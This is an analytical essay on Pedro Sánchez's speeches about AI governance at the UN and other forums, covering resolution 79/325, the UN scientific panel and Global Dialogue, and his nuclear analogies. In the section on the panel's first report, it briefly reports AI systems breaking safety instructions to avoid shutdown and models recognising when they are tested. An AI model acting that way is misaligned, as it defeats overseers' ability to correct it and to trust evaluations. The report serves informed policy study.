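# Pedro Sánchez's speeches on AI governance at the UN and international forums

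## The UN's work on AI and Spain's part in it

Pedro Sánchez, the leader of Spain's Socialist party, has been prime minister since 2018 (his official title is President of the Government). In speeches since September 2024, he has argued that states should write the rules for artificial intelligence together at the United Nations, instead of leaving that to a few companies and their host governments.

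Sánchez's speeches repeatedly refer to a UN process on AI in which Spaniards have taken part at almost every stage. It began with a group of outside experts in October 2023. World leaders issued a declaration in September 2024, and the General Assembly passed a resolution in August 2025. The first scientific report and the first meeting of governments followed in July 2026.

### The advisory body and its seven recommendations

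António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 and gave it twelve months to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend improvements. The UN selected 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies and civil society and served in a personal capacity, so nothing they signed committed their employers or countries.

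James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google's parent company, and Carme Artigas of Spain co-chaired the body, which could only advise. *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024), Digital Watch's record of a UN event that September, identifies Artigas as Spain's former secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a post she still held when the body started work. Spain had the rotating presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2023, which put her in charge of the member states' side in the talks with the European Parliament on the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI systems, which includes fines. For some weeks she negotiated the Act while co-chairing the UN body. The two sides reached a political deal in December 2023, and she left the government soon afterwards.

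*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, came out on 19 September 2024. Its central argument is about which countries take part in governing AI. The body's members looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, from the OECD's principles of 2019 to the Seoul ministerial declaration of 2024. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. Spain was not among those seven countries, so it has its own interest in a wider forum. The count is good evidence that most of the world has had no say, but not that a forum of 193 states would produce better rules or do so in time.

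The report ends in seven recommendations. Only some of them have become institutions.

| Recommendation | What the body proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | A yearly report on capabilities, opportunities and risks, with shorter papers in between | The Assembly created it in August 2025 |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Twice-yearly meetings of governments and others | The Assembly created it in August 2025, with one meeting a year |
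| 3. Standards exchange | A register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems | No body in the 2025 resolution |
| 4. Capacity development network | Linked centres that share trainers, computing power and data | No body in the 2025 resolution |
| 5. Global fund | Money and in-kind help for countries without computing power, data or testing tools | No fund in the 2025 resolution |
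| 6. Data framework | Common definitions and standards for AI training data | No framework in the 2025 resolution |
| 7. AI office | A small unit in the UN Secretariat to support the rest | Partly: a UN office with a wider digital remit |

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which dates from 1 January 2025, partly matches what the advisory body wanted. It coordinates the panel's secretariat, but it handles digital technology in general rather than AI alone.

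The Assembly created the two bodies that study and discuss AI, but its resolution did not include the proposals for rich countries and companies to share computing power, data or money. Developing countries had pressed hardest on those points.

The advisory body also did not propose an international AI agency. Its members preferred a light arrangement for the time being, but wrote that AI might require "harder functions", including monitoring, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more acute. Sánchez endorsed the recommendations in New York the same month.

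### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, world leaders at the Summit of the Future adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Compact covers digital technology broadly, from internet access to data. Its firmest content on AI is states' decisions to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly recalled both decisions a year later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

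The proposed global fund on AI got less support in the Compact. In the text, states ask the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options that take the advisory body's idea for a fund into account. Ebba Busch, then deputy prime minister of Sweden, which had run the Compact negotiations with Zambia, read this generously at the September event recorded by Digital Watch, saying the Compact encouraged establishing the fund.

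None of this binds states. The Compact is part of a General Assembly resolution, and under the UN Charter the Assembly can only recommend how governments should behave at home. A country that ignores the Compact breaks a political promise but faces no legal consequence. The Assembly can, however, create its own bodies, so the panel and the dialogue could go ahead without a treaty or ratification by any parliament.

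### Resolution 79/325

The Compact didn't specify how many experts there would be, who would pick them, or what they could say. The Assembly's president usually asks two countries to run negotiations on a text like this as co-facilitators. They circulate drafts, collect objections and look for wording that no country will vote against. Spain and Costa Rica were the co-facilitators for this text, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

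The delegations wanted different things from it. According to the United Nations' official summary of that meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. He said the group's flexibility in the talks should not be mistaken for giving up on its priorities, above all help in building AI capacity. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

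The resolution gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years. They publish a summary report each year and thematic briefs when they see a need, and the co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly described the report as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may tell governments that a risk is growing and how strong the evidence is, but not that they should license, tax or ban anything. The panel synthesises existing research. The resolution doesn't let it inspect companies' models or demand their data, so it depends on what developers and outside researchers choose to publish. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue may cover military AI.

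The Dialogue has even less formal power. Governments, companies, scientists and civil society meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, to compare practices and discuss cooperation. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, then write a summary. Only the second meeting, in 2027, comes close to negotiation, because its co-chairs will consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priority areas. These will inform a review of the Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

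To choose the panel, the Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria, draws up a list of 40 names balanced by region and gender, and submits it to the General Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest before their appointment and on a continuing basis afterwards.

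The consensus of August 2025 did not hold when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About seventy of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation not to "regulate or stifle" strategic technologies.

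The complaint about regulation is weak, since neither body can regulate anything. American diplomats had also let the resolution pass six months earlier without forcing a vote, though they forced one on a different text that same morning. Whether the UN should spend its attention on AI is a political judgement that the wording of a resolution cannot settle. Two of the panel's 40 experts are American, but the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and its rejection of the panel that is supposed to inform everyone about AI limits what the panel can achieve.

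### The panel's first report and the Geneva meeting

The experts had about three months to prepare the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which they published on 1 July. They first met in March 2026 and held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day session in person, which Spain hosted in Madrid in April.

Its overall conclusion is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The experts cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. As an example of AI's benefits, they note that more than 3 million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the industry behind it is concentrated in a few countries.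 The United States has 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable.

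Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because they need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This tends to favour early action, but the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they argued recommendations would politicise the panel's work. The United Nations (2026) has announced a first comprehensive report for 2027.

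A week after the report was published, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it does not establish the panel's independence. The formal safeguards are considerable, because each member has promised to take no instructions from any government. Funding is a weaker point. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited donations, and the report thanks four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Spain was also one of the two countries that negotiated the panel's creation. The resolution does require such contributions to be public, which makes them easier to accept.

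The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the co-chairs' attendance figures as more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. More than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

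In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion of the summer's summits held later that month. Several participants were optimistic, and some saw Geneva as the first genuine chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and the way forward unclear, and pointed out that the Dialogue's mandate guarantees only one more meeting, which is due in New York in May 2027. Geneva produced a summary but no agreed commitments; the resolution required only a summary. Spain used the occasion to launch a coalition on protecting children.

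### What Spain contributed

Spain's most important contribution was co-facilitating the resolution, and Spanish officials have described this role in grander terms than necessary. In *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, reports Sánchez recalling that Spain and Costa Rica had steered the "first international consensus-driven resolution on global AI governance".

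The claim is wrong as worded, because the Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. Resolution 78/265, proposed by the United States in March, deals with safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and encourages states to develop ways of regulating and governing AI. Resolution 78/311, proposed by China in July, deals with international cooperation on building AI capacity. The first plainly covers governance, though Spain could argue that the second is more about capacity. The Assembly recalled both in the opening lines of resolution 79/325, which Spain helped to write. That resolution was, however, the first to create standing UN bodies for AI governance, which is arguably the greater achievement.

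Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced a voluntary contribution of 3 million euros to UN ODET in *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025). The digital minister, Óscar López, formalised the contribution in May 2025, while negotiations on the resolution were still under way. The contribution came with a plan for a branch of the office in Valencia.

That branch is now the AI Governance for Humanity Lab. In April 2026 the Spanish government announced that Ana García Robles, a Spanish telecommunications engineer, would run it, and the UN opened it on 28 May, alongside its first meetings. According to UN ODET's *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), the lab compares how countries govern AI, works to make their frameworks compatible and helps them put rules into practice. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist"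 artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Sánchez told the panel's Madrid meeting in April, five weeks before the lab opened, that governments and businesses were already defining standards for ethical AI there. His claim goes further than the UN's description, which mentions no power to set standards.

Spain also has a national on the panel, Román Orús, a physicist who co-founded the company Multiverse Computing. He serves as an individual scientist and does not represent the Spanish government.

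### AESIA

At home, Spain has AESIA, an agency that supervises AI systems. The government approved its statute in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Act requires every EU country to name authorities to do this work. Spanish sources called AESIA the first such agency in the world in 2024 and the first in Europe in 2026, while La Moncloa's *Spain spearheads an international coalition to protect children* (2026) calls it "a pioneer within the EU". The European claim is safer, provided it means a separate agency dedicated to AI. The world claim is defensible only under that same narrow definition, because China's internet regulator was already enforcing binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on AI-generated media in early 2023.

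## New York, 2024 and 2025: the case for rules made at the UN

Sánchez raised AI at the UN a year before the advisory body published its report. He and Guterres discussed a multilateral approach to it on 18 September 2023, according to the United Nations' *Readout of the Secretary-General’s meeting with H.E. Mr. Pedro Sánchez Pérez-Castejón* (2023). Two days later he devoted three sentences to AI in his general debate speech, published by the United Nations as *President of the Government’s Address to the 78th Session General Debate of* (2023). He said that AI's "vast possibilities do not outweigh the barely concealed risks" and that Europe should prepare the ground for regulation. He also offered Spain as the headquarters of "the future international artificial intelligence agency", which no government had yet agreed to create.

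### Two speeches in September 2024

Sánchez spoke at the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024, the day after world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future. La Moncloa's *At the Summit of the Future, Pedro Sánchez stresses the need to* (2024) summarises a speech mostly about reforming the UN and financing development, including through a global minimum tax on large fortunes. He turned to AI last, describing Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, as the first in the world. He said this experience was why Spain wanted the UN to have "a key role in defining a global governance system".

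Spain had little experience to offer yet. The EU's AI Act had been in force for less than two months and its first prohibitions would not apply until February 2025, so AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, had enforced nothing under it. A national agency can use its country's courts and laws against a company, which the UN cannot, so what Spain had learned from setting up AESIA was more useful to a government planning its own supervisor than to the UN.

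In another discussion at the summit that day, Sánchez named climate, gender equality and human rights as three critical challenges. Eduardo González, reporting for The Diplomat in Spain, led with the wealth tax and mentioned AI in passing. Some other leaders said much more about AI. *Asamblea General Documentos oficiales Septuagésimo noveno período de sesiones 6a sesión plenaria* (2024), the UN record of that afternoon's session, shows that Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, spent nearly his whole speech on it. He warned that people would no longer be able to tell what was real, that hundreds of millions of workers could lose their jobs, and that AI powered by fossil fuels would worsen the climate crisis. Guyana's president, Irfaan Ali, said AI could widen the gaps between countries. Sánchez made similar points a year later.

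His address to the general debate on 25 September had three themes: peace, democracy and development. He spoke at length about Ukraine, Gaza and climate change before turning to AI near the end. The AI passage is fewer than 200 words, under a tenth of the prepared Spanish text, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno de España* (2024). He made no promises on AI, but elsewhere in the address he made specific ones, such as raising Spain's contribution to the UN system by at least 25% for 2025 to 2027.

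Sánchez began that passage by saying new technologies have always frightened people. Some had said writing would destroy memory, printing would make thought shallower, and electricity was a silent killer in the home. He said the important question was whether people could direct progress and combine it with ethics. He then endorsed the advisory body's seven recommendations, so that decisions about AI would not stay in the hands of a few.

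Sánchez's examples are selective. He chose technologies whose critics now look foolish, which is weak evidence that people worried about AI are wrong. Nuclear weapons would have supported the opposite conclusion. Electricity did kill people at home, and it became much safer once governments and insurers insisted on wiring standards. This supports his conclusion that societies need to control a technology, but not his suggestion that the fear was misplaced. He was also more relaxed than in 2023, when he told the same assembly that the risks were at least as large as the possibilities.

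He did not say who "the few" were. The advisory body had referred more specifically to "a few multinational companies in a few countries" in the UN press release for its report. Sánchez next answered the "apostles of disaster" with figures on child mortality, university students, women in parliament and solar power, none of which bear on whether governments can control AI.

### The argument at the launch of the Global Dialogue

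On 25 September 2025, Sánchez devoted a whole speech to AI at the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York. A month earlier, the General Assembly had adopted the resolution that Spain and Costa Rica negotiated. The transcript is *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el evento Diálogo Global* (2025).

He started with the benefits of AI, which he said was already in people's phones, banks and hospitals, and was speeding up scientific discovery and making economies more productive. For the first time, he said, people could talk to machines in their own language and get an answer, which would make services more accessible.

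He then turned to the risks, starting with work. He said that AI would eliminate some jobs and create others, and that without planning, millions of people could be left unprotected. This is a good reason for governments to act but a fairly weak one for acting through the UN, since retraining, unemployment benefits and labour law are mostly national matters.

His next point, about inequality between countries, is much stronger. Not every country has the infrastructure, private investment or talent to develop and use AI, so the technology could widen already large gaps and create "a future of winners and losers". Countries with computing power and skilled engineers can adopt AI early, become more productive and attract more investment. The others have to rent systems from abroad, with little influence over the price, terms or how well the systems work in their languages. They can't fix this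 with national laws, and most have no seat in the smaller groups that discuss AI.

Sánchez had identified a shortage of resources, but he mainly proposed a share in decisions, which doesn't give a country a data centre. He did not ask in the speech for the global fund that the resolution had left out.

Sánchez listed disinformation, manipulation by algorithms, mass surveillance and intrusion into private life as threats to human rights, and said they undermine trust in institutions and democracy. However, UN member governments carry out much of the world's mass surveillance. Sánchez said that a technology as powerful as AI must not be captured by private interests or authoritarian regimes, but he didn't explain how a forum that includes those regimes and seeks consensus would agree on rules against what they do. It could easily settle for wording vague enough to suit everyone.

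The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with eight abstentions and no votes against, although several of the governments present were violating it. The declaration was not binding, but campaigners have cited it against governments ever since. A UN text on AI could be useful in the same way if it were specific enough for people to tell when a government had broken it.

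Sánchez also mentioned autonomous weapons, increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks and the enormous energy consumption of the most advanced models. Weapons were outside the meeting's scope, because the Global Dialogue is not allowed to cover military AI, which the Security Council had debated the day before. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the meeting where Sánchez spoke as being about AI's social, economic and scientific implications.

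He concluded from this that AI is "unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable", in La Moncloa's translation. He argued that the problems cross borders, that no country can solve them alone, and that the UN is the legitimate and inclusive place to find agreement.

Even if no country can manage alone, it doesn't follow that the UN should make the rules. Like-minded states could sign a treaty, the United States and China could make a deal, or a large market such as the EU could set rules that foreign companies must follow to sell there. The UN's advantage is that every state takes part, which matters a great deal for addressing inequality between countries but much less for problems that require quick decisions or access to the leading companies' models.

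Sánchez also conceded more than he needed to by calling AI "unstoppable". The most advanced systems come from a few companies with very large data centres, and governments could in principle restrict both the companies and the data centres. He may only have meant that people will keep adopting AI, which is more plausible. But his main historical example was a technology that governments did restrict.

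### The comparison with atomic energy

Sánchez said that the UN had promoted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to put nuclear technology to peaceful use, and that no country had used nuclear weapons against another since then. This is true, but it is poor evidence for the agency, which has no say in whether a nuclear-armed state uses its weapons. The last nuclear attack was on Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country used the weapons in the twelve years before the agency was founded either, even during the Korean War. The usual explanations for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 are fear of retaliation, a growing taboo and some luck.

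His argument would have been better if he had talked about how few countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have it by the 1970s, and today nine do. The agency's inspections are part of the reason, along with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and American promises to defend allies. But the inspections have sometimes failed. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the agency before 1991, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

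Inspection is possible because a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and can be measured. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the records, and put seals and cameras on the stores. They also take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. They want to notice if a "significant quantity" goes missing. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

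AI has no real equivalent. The closest is the specialised chips developers use to train and run large models. Few companies make the most advanced ones, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and perhaps check how operators use them.

AI inspectors would still face problems that nuclear inspectors do not. A trained model is a file that people can copy and run on far fewer chips than it took to train. The same chips can run a harmless program or a dangerous one. The amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't change much, but developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on computing power would soon be out of date.

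The politics were different too. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency to the General Assembly in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined it. Its statute is a treaty, and part of the bargain was that countries accepting inspections would get help with civilian nuclear technology. The 2025 resolution on AI offered no comparable bargain. Sánchez touched on the civilian benefits when he credited atomic technology with advances in radiotherapy and proton therapy. Doctors were using both before the agency was founded in 1957, but it has since helped poorer countries to treat cancer.

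In 2023 Guterres said he would react favourably to an AI agency and suggested the IAEA as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance of*. The advisory body decided not to recommend one. One of its members, the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters that the world did not need an agency for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that". Another member said that the body did not yet recommend an agency with enforcement functions, according to Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*.

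In 2025 Sánchez no longer offered to host an agency. He used the IAEA's record to support a yearly discussion and a scientific panel, neither of which can carry out inspections. He returned to nuclear technology in *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain at the opening* (2026), where he mistakenly said that the non-proliferation treaty had expired. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. He was probably thinking of New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026.

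### The claim that there were no precedents

Right after the nuclear comparison, Sánchez said there were no precedents for the international governance of AI, although a treaty on it already existed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. On the day Sánchez spoke at the Summit of the Future, Andorra's head of government told the summit that his country was one of the first to sign. Costa Rica, Spain's partner on the UN resolution, had taken part in the negotiations for the treaty.

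Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and reduce risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government may apply the same obligations or choose different measures, which is a considerable loophole. Governments don't have to apply the convention to national security, and it doesn't cover defence. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, and was not yet in force when Sánchez spoke.

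His claim is therefore wrong as he put it. He could have correctly said that no binding rules on AI covered the whole world. The advisory body had similarly written a year earlier that no global framework existed.

The UN system itself already had an earlier agreement, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Like the Global Digital Compact, it isn't binding. Sánchez spoke at that year's UNESCO conference and, The Diplomat in Spain reported, stressed the importance of the recommendation encouraging governments to take concrete measures.

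The convention's negotiators could write binding obligations on human rights partly because China, Russia and most countries in Africa and Asia did not take part. A UN agreement would include all of these countries and would probably have to be weaker. Governments can start with a strict treaty among those willing to sign it and also work on a looser agreement at the UN. Spain could do this, since the EU signed the convention, but Sánchez did not mention it.

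He claimed two other firsts. He said Spain was the first EU country to put itself at the centre of the world debate on AI at the UN. Sweden could dispute this, because it and Zambia had led the negotiations on the Compact the year before. In the Spanish transcript, he also calls resolution 79/325 the first *major* consensus resolution on global AI governance. Which resolutions count as major is a matter of opinion, but La Moncloa's English summary left out the word, which makes the claim harder to defend.

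### The American objection

The day before Sánchez's speech, the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI in which members disagreed about whether to govern it centrally or through national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the United States totally rejected "efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported.

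The US argued that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies and work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The US also had a commercial aim. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, links Kratsios's speech to a July 2025 executive order on exporting American AI. Kratsios wanted American systems to become the global benchmark and offered to help partner countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. He also dismissed concern about existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

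Some American commentators were pleased, and the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised a "respectful but firm" speech that made clear the UN would not dictate American policy. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has that power, but UN bodies can gain powers over time, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about the future.

The American offer to partner countries is harder for Sánchez to answer. A government without data centres might get computing power sooner from an American export programme than from a UN process with no fund. But it would then depend on foreign companies and Washington's goodwill, and it would have no say in the rules. Sánchez was offering governments a say in the rules but no computing power. Many will want both, and they can buy American systems while taking part in the Dialogue.

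Sánchez did not name Kratsios or the United States in his speech the next day. He said the time to defend multilateralism as a way of dealing with challenges like AI is when people most question and attack it. This is more a statement of commitment than a reply, since it doesn't explain what the UN could achieve on AI without the country that has most of the computing power. Axios warned that the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with a future AI disaster.

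Sánchez could have given a better answer. American companies sell AI worldwide and have to follow the laws of the countries where they operate, whatever the US government thinks of the UN. If many governments used the Dialogue to make their national rules similar, the companies would have a strong reason to comply, and one set of requirements would cost them less than dozens. This would not need American consent, but it would work only if enough large markets took part, and it would not give anyone access to models that the companies keep to themselves.

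The American position is also recent. Under President Biden, the United States proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe convention, both in 2024. A later administration could change course again, though the Trump administration showed no sign of softening. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and said that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

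## New Delhi and Madrid, 2026: concentrated power and loss of human control

Sánchez addressed the same New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026. The Indian government hosted it, and representatives of more than a hundred countries attended, as González (2026) reported in *Sánchez calls in New Delhi for "an inclusive global framework"*. Sánchez's speech, given in English, was fewer than 500 words long, and he sounded more worried about AI itself than he had in New York.

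### Three risks and two remedies

In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez, en el plenario* (2026), Sánchez described "extreme concentration of power, misuse by malicious actors or loss of human control" as real and growing risks. He also cited AI's environmental impact and the danger of mass job losses, and said that current safeguards fall short.

In New Delhi, Sánchez mentioned only briefly the loss of human control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and he didn't say how it might happen. He had not included it among the risks he listed in New York five months earlier, and in 2024 he had dismissed the "apostles of disaster".

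Reducing one of his three risks can increase another, though Sánchez presented them as one problem with one answer. If only a few companies can build the most capable systems, governments have fewer places to inspect and the systems are easier to keep from criminals, but those companies have a great deal of power. If developers instead publish their models for anyone to download, no single company dominates, but nobody can recall a dangerous model and users can remove its safeguards. Governments often have to choose which of these dangers to reduce first.

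Sánchez's answer was to combine national frameworks with an inclusive global one, with the UN as "our vehicle of choice". His national examples were Spain's non-binding Charter of Digital Rights of 2021 and AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor. AESIA can enforce much of the EU's AI Act in Spain, but the Act leaves the large general-purpose models, which are the ones people worry about losing control of, to the European Commission. The national frameworks that matter most for this risk are in the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are. Sánchez did not say how a UN framework would influence either country.

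### The summit on military AI

Sánchez also said that military use of AI was "here to stay" and had to comply with international law. Spain had just hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. Sánchez mentioned the summit but not how it had gone.

Delegates from 85 countries met in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February, and 35 of those countries endorsed the non-binding final declaration, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). The declaration says that humans remain responsible for weapons that use AI, and encourages testing, risk assessments and clear chains of command. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsing countries by 26 February, and the list that Spain's foreign ministry keeps for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration*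 (2026) now has 45.

This is still fewer than the more than 50 countries that endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague, and the more than 60 that endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. RSIS noted that the new declaration was also the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported. Russia and India did not sign either, so Sánchez was alluding to a declaration that the host of the New Delhi summit had not signed. Five EU members are also missing, including Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia.

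According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, several delegates said that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about their relationship, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

The result is discouraging for Sánchez's wider argument. The declaration included no inspections or penalties, so signing it placed little burden on a government, and the countries with the largest armed forces still refused. The UN's new panel and Dialogue can't make up for this, because the General Assembly kept military AI out of their mandates. RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit, and argued that any future one would have to do more than produce documents.

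### The argument in Madrid

On 22 April the Scientific Panel opened its first in-person meeting in Spain's Congress of Deputies. Sánchez told the experts he was sorry that the event would probably not lead the news.

Sánchez said that a handful of companies were setting the course for AI, not societies, parliaments or elected governments, and "not even" the market. He spoke of a "silent colonialism", which he said was happening in Europe too, and of an oligarchy that serves only its own interests. He concluded that all nations should take part on an equal footing and that the UN should host the debate.

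Sánchez had a point about timing. Companies decide what to build and when to release it, and legislators usually react afterwards. The EU began work on its AI Act before ChatGPT existed and, halfway through, had to add rules for the kind of model behind it. But he exaggerated when he left governments out. The United States decides which countries can buy the most advanced American chips, and China's government directs money to its AI companies and censors their products.

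It is also unclear why the UN should deal with concentrated economic power. Governments normally do this through competition law, which allows them to block mergers, fine companies or break them up. The European Commission and American courts can take these measures against the companies Sánchez had in mind, but the UN can't, and the panel he was addressing may not even recommend them.

His historical examples were better than those of 2024 because he chose technologies that had done real damage, rather than ones whose critics now look foolish. The steam engine brought industrial growth but also child labour and inhumane working hours. Nuclear science led to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Social networks were supposed to make society more open and democratic, but he agreed with Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, that they had become a "failed state". He said that scientists, unions,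 businesses and legislators together had turned the industrial revolution into better lives, and that governments and scientists had limited the use of nuclear power.

The factory example mainly supports national law. Britain's parliament restricted child labour in the textile mills in 1833, and other countries passed their own laws over the following decades. Governments created the International Labour Organization only in 1919, and it helped to spread rules that some countries had already tried. This suggests that the UN could be useful on AI once there are national rules worth copying, but that countries shouldn't wait for it.

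Sánchez made his mistake about the non-proliferation treaty in the nuclear example, the only one of the three with a treaty at its centre. The official translators wrote that the treaty "has now expired", but the Spanish transcript, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno en la inauguración de la primera reunión* (2026), uses the vaguer "se ha superado", which could mean that events had overtaken it. Either way, he then asked the nuclear powers to negotiate a new treaty, which fits New START and its cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for each side. By confusing the two treaties, Sánchez dismissed his best example of a lasting global agreement on a dangerous technology.

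Near the end, Sánchez conceded that regulation alone would struggle to steer AI without the companies' backing. The Spanish word, "acuerdo", is stronger and means agreement. This fits poorly with his attack on the companies, because if they really served only their own interests, their agreement would be hard to get and a poor foundation for public rules. He may have meant only that governments lack the expertise to write good rules alone, which is true.

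### His figures

Sánchez supported his argument about concentration with more numbers than he had used in any earlier speech on AI. Most of them match published sources, but he left out the sources' caveats.

He said that one country, which he did not name at first, has 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI, while the EU has 5%. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, gives matching figures of 74% for the United States and 4.8% for the EU, with China at 14%, based on data from the research group Epoch AI.

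However, the data cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because researchers can count only the machines they can find. Chinese capacity is particularly uncertain. Haag calls the figures unreliable because China hides much of what it builds and smuggled chips do not appear in any statistics. The true American share could therefore be well below 74%, but the EU is very unlikely to have anywhere near as much capacity as the United States, which is the comparison Sánchez cared about.

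His claim that five American companies have almost 60% of the generative AI market is much less well supported. He did not name a source, and estimates vary widely. Global Market Insights' *Generative AI Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026), which came out after the speech, gives OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia 71% of the market. MarketsandMarkets' *Top Generative AI Companies* gives the same five companies 45–50%. The two firms evidently define the market differently.

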